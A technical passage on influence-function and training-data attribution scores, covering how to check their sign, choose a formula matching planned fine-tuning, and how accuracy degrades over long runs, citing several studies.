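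The earlier version's definitions would produce this pattern. If the score and the usefulness are both changes in loss, they rise together, and accuracy falls as they rise. The earlier version reports the same two correlations, so the plots probably date from it. But the program would also produce these numbers if it calculated loss reductions and ranked accuracy from highest to lowest. The axes are labeled only "rank", in the dissertation as well, and don't show which end is best.

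The plots show that the score and the usefulness were closely related, but not whether a high score meant a helpful dataset. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that it did, at least in that case. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly added the breast cancer dataset with the highest score, the loss often fell sooner than when they chose at random. If high scores had marked harmful data, choosing them should have done worse than choosing at random. This evidence is also incomplete, because the paper might have used "highest" to mean "best", even if the best score was numerically the lowest. The dissertation links to the code for the experiments, which is a better place to check the sign than the printed formula.

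A wrong sign would be hardest to notice in the version of the private appraisal that reveals only a yes or no, because neither party sees a number that might look suspicious. If the threshold is zero, the wrong sign gives the buyer a yes for each dataset estimated to be harmful and a no for each estimated to be helpful.

### What a score without a sign leaves out

Some measures of influence have no sign. The *gradient norm*, for example, is the length of a dataset's total gradient, so it is never negative. Xu and colleagues list an advantage of this measure, which is that it doesn't require a test set. For a buyer this is also a weakness, because two buyers with the same model and opposite goals would get the same number. In the ten-point example, the points at 2 and −2 both have a gradient norm of 2, but adding the first lowers the loss and adding the second raises it.

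The gradient norm had a correlation of −1 with the true loss reduction on the mislabelled digit datasets, so it ranked them exactly backwards. On the plane and car photographs, however, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of +1. The large gradients came from wrong labels in the digit experiment and from cars, which the buyer needed, in the photograph experiment.

Reversing the gradient norm would correct the ranking of the digit datasets but make the ranking of the photographs wrong. A buyer who doesn't know why a dataset produces large gradients cannot tell whether a large norm means the dataset is more useful or less. The influence score avoids this problem by comparing the dataset's gradient with the evaluation gradient.

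The absolute value of an influence score doesn't show whether a training example raises or lowers the loss. Barshan and colleagues rank training examples by absolute influence to explain a prediction. This is reasonable for their purpose, because an example that pushed the model towards a mistake can explain the mistake. Ranking data for purchase this way would put the most harmful candidates next to the most helpful ones.

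Examples can also be called "harmful" based on a score that has no sign. Grens and colleagues multiply an example's influence on a prediction by the model's error on that example, then take the absolute value. They call examples with high values harmful, but add that these examples don't necessarily make the prediction worse. For each of the two wavelengths they plotted, six of the ten most influential examples were also among the ten most "harmful". Their measure can be used to choose spectra to inspect, but a buyer should not use it to reject data.

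The new score proposed in *Flat Validation Minima* is also always positive. In a test on photographs, many of them wrongly labelled, it ranked a randomly chosen mislabelled image and a randomly chosen correctly labelled one in the right order about 96% of the time. But the score has no zero point that separates data that would help the buyer from data that would do damage.

Rescaling can remove the zero point from a score that started with one. Dashboards often convert scores to a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. In the ten-point example, this makes a group of three helpful candidates look identical to a group of three harmful ones:

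| Candidates | Estimated loss reductions | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| −3, −2 and −1 | −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

The top candidate has a perfect score in both groups, but in the second group the buyer should refuse all three. If the lowest and highest original scores are −1 and 2, the break-even point moves from zero to one third after rescaling, so a dataset with a rescaled score of 0.3 would do slight harm. A buyer can work this out only by keeping the original lowest and highest scores. Subtracting the average score causes the same problem. Dividing every score by the largest absolute value keeps the break-even point at zero and also gives a convenient range, from −1 to 1.

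Even with the right convention, the sign of a score close to zero is weak evidence. *Flat Validation Minima* defines an estimator's error as the probability that its score has the wrong sign. The paper's upper limit on this error gets looser as the average scores of helpful or harmful examples approach zero. In one experiment, the scores of correctly labelled images shrank towards zero as the researchers tuned the model on the validation data. A buyer should treat candidates with scores near zero as undecided.

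### Checking the sign before buying

**Score a copy of the evaluation data.** The buyer treats the evaluation set as if a seller had offered it. Its average gradient is then the evaluation gradient itself, and the score per example is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{eval}}$$

If the training loss has positive curvature in every direction, this number is positive whenever the evaluation gradient isn't zero. A negative result therefore means the program uses the opposite convention. Barshan and colleagues rely on the same fact when they divide by the square root of an example's influence on itself. In the ten-point example, where the buyer's target is 1, a candidate at 1 has an estimated loss reduction of 0.1 but a score of −1 under Koh and Liang's convention.

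The buyer should average the scores over the whole copied test set, since a single test case can conflict with the others and score below zero. Negative curvature in the Hessian can also make the average negative even when the sign convention is right, so the buyer should run this check with enough damping to remove that curvature. The check needs very little computation and no training. The copied cases must stay out of any later training data, or the evaluation loss will no longer measure how the model does on unseen cases.

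The buyer can check the sign by scoring mislabelled data. It takes examples whose labels it trusts, from outside the training and evaluation sets, and scores each one with the right label and again with a wrong one. For a language model, the buyer can create the wrong versions by swapping answers between questions. The wrong versions should score lower on average. The test also shows whether the score responds to mislabelling, which is common in real datasets.

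This check needs more than a few examples. *Flat Validation Minima* applied Koh and Liang's method to a fully trained image network, and the method ranked a mislabelled image below a correctly labelled one in only 66% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Using the best saved copy of the network from earlier in training raised this to 79%. The images were already in the training set, so the results may differ for new data, but these error rates suggest comparing averages over hundreds of examples.

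Results can come out reversed even when the formula has the right sign. After the researchers tuned the network on the validation data, the standard influence score ordered only 42% of pairs correctly. If the copy of the evaluation data scores above zero but the mislabelled data scores higher than the correctly labelled data, the sign is probably right and the estimate is wrong.

Looking through the highest-scoring examples is a poor substitute for either check, because helpful examples can look like mistakes. Barshan and colleagues found that the most influential examples are often outliers or have wrong labels. For one image network, they collected the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The network gave these training images an average probability of only 0.511, so it handled many of them badly.

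The buyer can check the sign by briefly training two copies of the model from the same parameters, one on the highest-scoring examples and the other on the same number of the lowest-scoring examples, with the same settings and number of steps. If the sign is right, the copy trained on the highest-scoring examples should finish with the lower evaluation loss. In the ten-point example, one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 on the point at 2 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32. The same step on the point at −1 raises it to 0.605.

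This check requires data to train on, which a seller may not provide before a sale. A buyer can instead set aside part of the data it already owns to use as the candidates, and train a model on the rest. Choosing candidates from the top and bottom of the ranking makes the difference as large as possible, so a short run may be enough to show it. Repeating the runs with a few random seeds shows whether the difference is larger than chance alone would produce.

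If the sign is wrong, the bottom-ranked candidates will consistently beat the top-ranked ones. If the two groups perform about equally, flipping the sign won't help. In an experiment on images of clothing, Li and colleagues found that ranking candidates by the effect of one training step gave an order almost unrelated to ranking them by the inverse-Hessian score. Both rankings used the same sign convention, but they described different kinds of training.

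## Choosing the formula that matches the planned training

An example that lowers the evaluation loss after one small training step can raise it after a long run. A buyer therefore needs the score that fits the planned training. The table covers three common plans, and in each case a positive score means the data helps.

| Planned training | Score | Estimated loss reduction | What the buyer needs |
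|---|---|---|---|
| Add the example and retrain to an optimum | Inverse-Hessian score | $\frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$ | Two gradients and the curvature of the old training loss |
| Take one small step on the example | Gradient dot product | $\eta\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top g_z$ | Two gradients and the learning rate $\eta$ |
| Run a fixed fine-tuning schedule | Trajectory-based score | A sum over training steps, given below | Saved copies of the model from a run without the example |

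### One small step

A training step on the candidate $z$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_z$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives the new evaluation loss:

$$L_{\text{eval}}(\theta - \eta\, g_z) \approx L_{\text{eval}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top g_z + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_z^\top H_{\text{eval}}\, g_z$$

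If the learning rate is small, $\eta^2$ is much smaller than $\eta$, so the last term is negligible and the loss reduction is about $\eta\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top g_z$. This is positive when the step that lowers the loss on the candidate also lowers the loss on the buyer's test cases. The formula doesn't contain the Hessian of the old training loss or assume that the model is at an optimum.

In the ten-point example, a step on the point at 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 has an estimated loss reduction of 0.2. The true reduction is 0.18, and the dropped term accounts for the difference. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate is 2 but the true reduction is zero, because the step moves the parameter past the target to 2.

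If the buyer would otherwise have spent the step on old data with gradient $g_{\text{old}}$, the gain from the purchase is $\eta\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top (g_z - g_{\text{old}})$. This subtracts the same amount from every candidate, so it changes the break-even point but not the ranking. A candidate with a small positive $g_{\text{eval}}^\top g_z$ may lower the loss less than another step on data the buyer already owns.

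### A fixed training run

Most buyers will fine-tune for a fixed number of steps, more than one but usually too few to reach an optimum. For each step that trains on the candidate, a trajectory-based score tracks the effect through the rest of the run.

Suppose that training on the candidate displaces the parameters by a small amount $\Delta$ from where they would otherwise have been. At the next step, $k$, the displacement changes the training gradient by about $H_k \Delta$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian on that step's *batch*, the group of examples used for one step. After the step, the displacement is

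$$\Delta - \eta_k H_k \Delta = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\Delta$$

Every later step multiplies the displacement by another matrix of this kind. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give the formula for the total effect on the final parameters. Written as a loss reduction for a run of $T$ steps, numbered from 0, it is

$$\text{loss reduction}(z) \approx \sum_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{B}\; g_{\text{eval}}^\top\, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1})\; g_{z,k}$$

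The sum covers the steps that use the candidate. $B$ is the batch size, $g_{z,k}$ is the candidate's gradient at step $k$, and $g_{\text{eval}}$ is the evaluation gradient at the end of the run.

The product of matrices describes how later training erases the candidate's effect. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies a displacement by 0.9 in a direction with curvature 10, and by 0.99 in a direction with curvature 1. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the displacement remains in the first direction and 61% in the second. The same example can therefore have different scores early and late in the schedule. If the buyer follows fine-tuning with another stage, such as safety training, the product should include that stage's matrices too.

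The buyer can run the planned schedule on its own data, since it can't record a run on data it doesn't have. It can save copies of the model along the way and use them to score each candidate as if it had been an extra item in some of the batches. This requires one training run instead of one for each candidate.

The exact formula requires the parameters from every training step. For a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, 10,000 steps would fill 20 terabytes. According to the 2024 paper by Bae and colleagues, no one had done the exact calculation on a model with more than about 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, called SOURCE, divides the training run into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. They used six saved copies of the model, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as an influence calculation on one copy. The largest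 model they tested had 120 million parameters.

Within one segment of $K$ steps, SOURCE replaces the inverse curvature $1/\sigma$ in each direction with

$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the inverse-Hessian score, so a fixed run behaves like retraining. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, the learning rate times the number of steps, as in the gradient dot product, so the run behaves like a few small steps.

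The damped inverse $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ has a similar shape to the formula for $K$ steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. A buyer can therefore base the damping $\lambda$ on the planned training run, whereas researchers otherwise tune it by hand. A run of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to a damping of 1, and a run ten times as long corresponds to 0.1. These formulas describe plain gradient descent, so Adam and other optimisers that rescale each parameter's step require a further correction.

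### How the choice changes a ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters, an evaluation gradient of $(1, 1)$, and a Hessian with a curvature of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Candidate A has gradient $(2, 0)$ and candidate B has gradient $(0, 1)$. The dot product with the evaluation gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B, so a buyer planning one small step should choose A. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian first gives 0.2 for A and 1 for B, so a buyer planning to retrain to an optimum should choose B. A has the larger gradient, but the loss on the old data curves ten times as sharply in A's direction, so retraining with A moves the parameters less.

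Candidate C has gradient $(2, -1)$. Its dot product is 1 and its inverse-Hessian score is −0.8, so it helps a buyer who takes one step and harms a buyer who retrains. The next table gives trajectory-based scores for a learning rate of 0.01, assuming that the gradients and curvature stay constant and the candidate is in the training data throughout. Like the other scores in this example, these omit the factor $1/n$.

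| Training steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.096 | 0.035 |
| 19 | 0.173 | 0.174 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.634 | −0.434 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 1.000 | −0.800 |

B overtakes A at step 19, the same step at which C becomes harmful. The damped inverse for a 100-step run gives 0.18 for A and 0.5 for B. This order is right, but both numbers are too low.

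Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of formula matters on real data. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 small FashionMNIST images of clothing and ranked 1,000 candidate images for each of 1,000 test images. Logistic regression reaches its optimum almost exactly, so unfinished training could not explain any disagreement.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and 0 if they do so for half the pairs. Between the effect of one step and the inverse-Hessian score, τ was 0.043, so the rankings agreed on about 52% of pairs. The two methods also agreed only 52% of the time on whether an image would raise or lower the loss. Agreement was better at the top, where the rankings shared 38% of their highest-ranked 5%, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

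Five steps gave almost the same ranking as one, with a τ of 0.957. A small neural network trained on colour photographs showed the same pattern, with a τ of 0.970 between one step and five but only 0.058 between one step and the inverse-Hessian score. The dot product can therefore describe a very short run well but be nearly useless for predicting the result of retraining.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) compared the two scores on a language model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model to predict which of two summaries people preferred, making three passes through about 8,500 pairs. The two scores largely agreed on which training examples were worst, but their agreement on which were best was close to chance.

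Removing the 30% of examples that the dot product rated most helpful reduced the retrained model's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Removing the inverse-Hessian score's top 30% reduced accuracy only to about 56%, so the dot product was better at finding helpful data. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest this is because helpful examples lie in flat directions, where curvature matters little. Another reason may be that the training run was short, which is closer to taking a few small steps than to retraining to an optimum.

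The inverse-Hessian score seemed better at finding harmful data, but the evidence is weak. Removing the 10% of data it ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on all the data, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### What the inverse-Hessian score estimates for an unfinished network

For a network that has not reached an optimum, researchers calculate the inverse-Hessian score with damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. In 2022, Bae and colleagues worked out what this score estimates and named that quantity the *proximal Bregman response*.

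They replaced the training objective with one for which the current model is already optimal. In the version for an added example, which Grosse and colleagues use, the new parameters minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the current parameters, whether or not training has finished. The middle term rewards fitting the candidate, and the last term penalises moving the parameters. $D_i$ is the *Bregman divergence*, which penalises changing the model's prediction on old example $i$. It is the loss at the new prediction minus the value given by the linear approximation to the loss around the current prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the new and current predictions, so it doesn't depend on the true label. For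 both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, minimising this penalty is equivalent to training on the old examples with the model's current predictions as the labels.

When $\epsilon = 0$, the best choice is to leave the model as it is. The rate at which the best parameters move as $\epsilon$ increases is exactly $-(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z$, so the estimated loss reduction is

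$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z$$

For an unfinished network, the inverse-Hessian score estimates the gain from fitting the candidate while staying close to the current parameters and predictions, not the gain from retraining. *Steering by Influence* likewise describes the modified formula as the exact influence for a different object.

To test this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes under three kinds of training. The table shows Spearman correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

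| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily arise by chance. The scores still matched the proximal Bregman response much better than they matched either kind of retraining. In a small language model, unfinished training was the largest source of the mismatch with retraining.

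No buyer plans to train on this modified objective, so its usefulness depends on how closely the planned run resembles it. Light fine-tuning that mixes in old data resembles it in keeping the model near its current predictions. Training on data bought to teach a new skill is a worse match. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network. They tested their calculations against the proximal Bregman response but did not examine how well that response describes real training.

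### Making the scores affordable for language models

The dot product requires no curvature, but the other two scores do. Grosse and colleagues made the inverse-Hessian score practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters using *EK-FAC*, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It makes several approximations in turn:

- It uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of its parameters.
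- It treats the layers as independent, so a change in one layer doesn't affect the curvature in another.
- Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the layer's output. Two small matrices, one for each, then stand in for the layer's large curvature matrix.
- It keeps the directions that the two small matrices imply but measures the curvature along each direction again from data. This is the eigenvalue correction.

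A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 280 trillion entries. The two small matrices have about 34 million in total. The main computations are passes over a sample of training data to estimate the matrices and a decomposition of each matrix. The buyer does these only once. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out attention, and only to models before fine-tuning.

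A buyer who builds on an open-weight model often doesn't have the model's training data. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with code-writing models in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, and estimated the curvature from a public collection of code instead. How well this works depends on how closely the public data resembles the original training data.

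The evidence on the eigenvalue correction is mixed. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that better curvature approximations consistently gave better scores, and that most of the error came from the curvature values that the correction repairs. The networks it tested were small and classified 8-by-8-pixel images. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit in language models and left the correction out, which saved a pass over the training data. A buyer who wants more accuracy than EK-FAC provides can refine its estimate iteratively, as ASTRA does in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

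**Projected gradients.** Another way to save computation is to compress every gradient from billions of numbers to a few thousand. With a projection matrix $P$, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(P g_{\text{eval}})^\top (P H P^\top)^{-1} (P g_z)$$

Projecting the gradients discards whatever part of them lies outside the chosen directions. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a projection to about 4,000 numbers, the projection matrix $P$ would take up 128 terabytes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, reduced this to about one gigabyte with LoGra, which separately compresses the signals entering each layer and the gradients at its output.

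On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of data, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the memory. Some of the speed comes from saving the compressed gradients and reusing them for each new test case, so a buyer who scores each candidate once against one evaluation set will probably gain less.

One version of LoGra keeps only the directions with the highest estimated curvature. Choe and colleagues justify this by comparing it to damping, but damping only shrinks the contribution of flat directions, while projection removes it completely. In the two-parameter example, keeping only the steeper direction would leave A's score at 0.2 and reduce B's from 1 to 0, which would reverse the ranking for a buyer who plans to retrain.

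LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, first trains the model briefly on a small sample of the candidate data, so a buyer needs a sample from the seller before starting. It then compares projected gradients at several saved copies of the model and adds up the results to get a trajectory-based score. It omits the step matrices and the inverse Hessian, so most of its computation goes into finding a gradient for every candidate at every saved copy. It also divides out the length of the gradients, so the scores can rank examples but don't estimate the loss reduction.

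Many developers fine-tune a language model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of added ones, called a *low-rank adapter* or LoRA. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained about 0.12% of their model's weights this way. If the buyer also plans to train only an adapter, the formula needs only the adapter's gradients and curvature, and ignoring the frozen weights causes no error.

DataInf, a method designed for such adapters, estimates a layer's curvature from the gradients $g_i$ of the old examples. It then replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses, which has a closed form:

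$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

DataInf needs only one pass over the old gradients, with no matrix to invert and no iterations, but its curvature correction is weak. However many parameters the layer has, the fractions by which the formula reduces movement in each direction add up to less than 1, so it can halve the movement in at most one direction. The exact inverse would at least halve it in every direction where the curvature exceeds $\lambda$. With thousands of adapter weights, DataInf can therefore give nearly the same ranking as the dot product.

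### Recent tests on language models

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores can be used to identify the training data behind something a model has learned. They removed every sentence with a particular grammatical feature, or every sentence supporting a particular fact, from a training corpus. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, and kept the test questions that only the full-corpus model got right. A good score should rank the removed sentences highest for those questions.

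In a comparison of three methods, K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was best on all four grammatical features. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, was best on facts. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, was always the weakest. This fits the theory, because the models had trained on their data for a long time.

Even the best results varied widely. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right feature for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". At most 35% of the top ten supported the right fact. BM25, a search method that only matches words, found the reflexives perfectly. Some highly ranked sentences without the right feature were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain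 some of the smaller differences.

In one test on facts, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as a city and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A buyer who uses normalised scores should check whether short items dominate the top of the list.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts and tested whether scores could identify the documents that taught each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. For TRAK, a method based on projected gradients, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%. All the other gradient methods stayed below 35%, including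 SOURCE, so choosing a formula designed for fixed training runs was not enough to get a good ranking.

A few important tokens determined what the model learned, but the rest of the document obscured their effect. The usual loss makes this problem worse because its gradient contains a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes almost nothing. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the *negative log-odds*, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. With both changes, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a separate test, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 46% with both changes, compared with 30% without them.

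A buyer should be cautious about copying these changes. They help trace facts that the model has already learned, but a buyer wants to know what new data would teach it. The factor of $1 - p$ correctly gives a low score to text that the model already predicts well, and removing it would make familiar data look valuable. Keeping only the highest token scores would also hide the parts of a document that would raise the buyer's loss.

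### When loss is a poor stand-in

A buyer may care about loss only as a substitute for something else, such as the number of correct answers. Li and colleagues compared loss with two alternatives, the *logit* and the *margin*. The logit is the raw number a model gives the right answer before converting its outputs to probabilities. The margin is the logit minus the highest raw number given to a wrong answer. For one training step on the clothing images, the ranking by loss had a Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the ranking by margin and 0.41 with the ranking by logit.

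They then trained a network on photographs, 20% of them mislabeled, removed the 10% of examples rated most harmful, and retrained. With TracIn, which adds up dot products over saved copies of the model, accuracy rose by 1.06 percentage points when they scored by loss and 3.20 when they scored by logit. But with the inverse-Hessian score, scoring by logit detected wrong labels less well than scoring by loss, so neither measure is best for every formula.

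In a language model, the choice of formula determined which errors the scores could detect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 with wrong answers and another 500 with explanations that belonged to other questions. They measured detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.1. For the wrong answers, scores based on the answer's logit or margin reached 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the loss over the explanation reached 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, dot-product scores reached 0.60 when based on the explanation loss and 0.24 when based on the answer margin.

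The answer is often one token among many, so the average loss over a whole response can obscure the loss on the answer. A buyer who wants correct answers can calculate the evaluation gradient from the answer token alone. The same formulas, with the sign reversed, work for a logit or margin.

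## How accuracy falls in long fine-tuning runs

An influence score relies on gradients and curvature measured at particular parameter values. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and therefore the gradients and curvature, so a score calculated before a run becomes less reliable as the run continues. In some experiments, the agreement between estimated and true effects starts high and falls almost to zero.

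### How the error builds up

The gradient dot product leaves out a term that grows with the square of the learning rate, so dividing the learning rate by 10 divides the error in a single training step by about 100. In the ten-point example, where the buyer wants the parameter to be 1, a step on the point at 2 has an error of 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0002 at a learning rate of 0.01.

Taking more small steps to cover the same distance brings the error back. After $T$ steps on the candidate, the parameters have moved by roughly $-\eta T g_z$, so a prediction from the starting slope is wrong by about

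$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta T)^2\, g_z^\top H_{\text{eval}}\, g_z$$

Ten steps at 0.01 have an error of 0.027, slightly more than one step at 0.1, because the candidate's own gradient also shrinks over the ten steps. Remeasuring both gradients before every step would cut the total error to 0.0018. Trajectory-based scores get part of this benefit by using saved copies of the model, but those copies come from a run without the candidate, so the scores still don't account for gradient changes that the candidate causes.

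The table continues training on the point at 2 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Parameter | Estimate from the starting slope | True loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 1.0 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 1.303 | 2.0 | 0.454 |
| 20 | 1.757 | 4.0 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 1.990 | 10.0 | 0.010 |

The true gain peaks at step 7, when the parameter is closest to the target, and then almost disappears. By step 50 the estimate is nearly a thousand times too large. A real run mixes in other data, so one example rarely moves the model this far.

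Negative curvature is a further problem in neural networks. In a direction with negative curvature, later training steps enlarge the displacement that an example caused instead of shrinking it. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a curvature of about −5 in one direction of an image network. If that curvature stayed constant, a learning rate of 0.01 would enlarge a displacement by 5% at each step and about 130-fold over 100 steps.

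They also proved an upper limit on how far apart two runs can drift when one of them gives some examples an extra weight of $\epsilon$:

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{with}} - \theta_{\text{without}} \rVert \le C\epsilon\, S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right)$$

$S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, $C$ bounds how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and $A$ bounds how fast the loss and its gradient can change. Because $S$ appears in an exponent, even a small weight can eventually produce a displacement too large for a straight-line prediction to be accurate.

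An upper limit can greatly overstate the drift, so Schioppa and colleagues measured it. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT, an early language model, on film reviews and a ResNet on photographs. In both networks, the distance between the runs with and without the extra weight grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 for each unit of $S$, so every extra 0.01 in $S$ multiplied the distance by between 1.35 and 3.7.

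A second experiment slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time and compared the changes in test loss with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and also declined. The order of the data was the same in every run, so reshuffling cannot explain the decline.

### Leaving one example out of one step

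*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured where the error comes from. The researchers recorded a training run, removed one example from the batch at a single step, and repeated the rest of the run with the same batches. They left the example in if it appeared again in a later pass through the data. The true effect is the final evaluation loss of the altered run minus that of the original, so a positive value means the example helped.

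They divide the error into three parts:

- **Configuration error** occurs when the formula describes different training from what actually happened. The batches, data order and learning rates are easy to copy from the training log. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, is harder to account for.
- **Algorithm error** comes from the straight-line approximation.
- **System error** comes from rounding and from small unpredictable differences in how graphics chips carry out a calculation. In these experiments it was small.

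On a small network for handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues corrected the formula to account for the optimiser and examined the remaining error. Almost all of it came from misjudging how far the parameters would move, and little came from the curvature of the evaluation loss.

*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* argues that the curvature of the evaluation loss is the main problem, because sharp curvature can ruin an estimate even if the predicted parameter shift is exactly right. The size of the shift may explain the disagreement. Removing one example from one step moves the parameters very little. If training on the purchased data moves them a thousand times as far in the same direction, the predicted effect grows a thousandfold, but the error from curvature grows a millionfold.

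### Why AdamW needs its own formula

Most trajectory-based formulas assume plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. However, developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$. At each step, AdamW changes the parameter by about $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$ and also shrinks it slightly.

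Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ can change how the candidates rank. Suppose gradients are usually about 1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, and the evaluation gradient is $(1, 1)$. Candidate A has gradient $(0.5, 0)$ and candidate B has $(0, 0.02)$. The dot product is 0.5 for A and 0.02 for B. After dividing each entry by its usual size, the scores are 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so B is the better purchase under AdamW.

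The running averages also carry an example's effect into later steps, even those that don't use it. And because $v$ contains a square, doubling an example's gradient doesn't simply double its effect. Deng and colleagues therefore follow each change through the parameters and both averages. This takes three times the memory and computation of the plain version. For language models, they reduced both by tracking ten small random selections of parameters and averaging the results.

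They tested both formulas on Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 512 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, and measured the effects on summaries of conversations. The table shows the Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects for 50 training examples.

| Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|
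| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

Using the right optimiser raised the correlation by 74% to 102%, but the correlation still fell as the learning rate increased. The learning rates in these runs were also very low. The schedule raised the rate gradually over 100 steps, but 512 examples in batches of 8 make only 64 steps, so the runs as described ended before the rate reached the values in the table. In a separate experiment on choosing data, the same researchers fully fine-tuned this model at 4 × 10⁻⁵, almost seven times the highest rate in the table.

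GPT-2, an older language model, gave better results. Deng and colleagues trained it for three passes through Wikipedia text in batches of 32. The table shows correlations for the AdamW formula, with those for the plain formula in brackets.

| Training data | Steps | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
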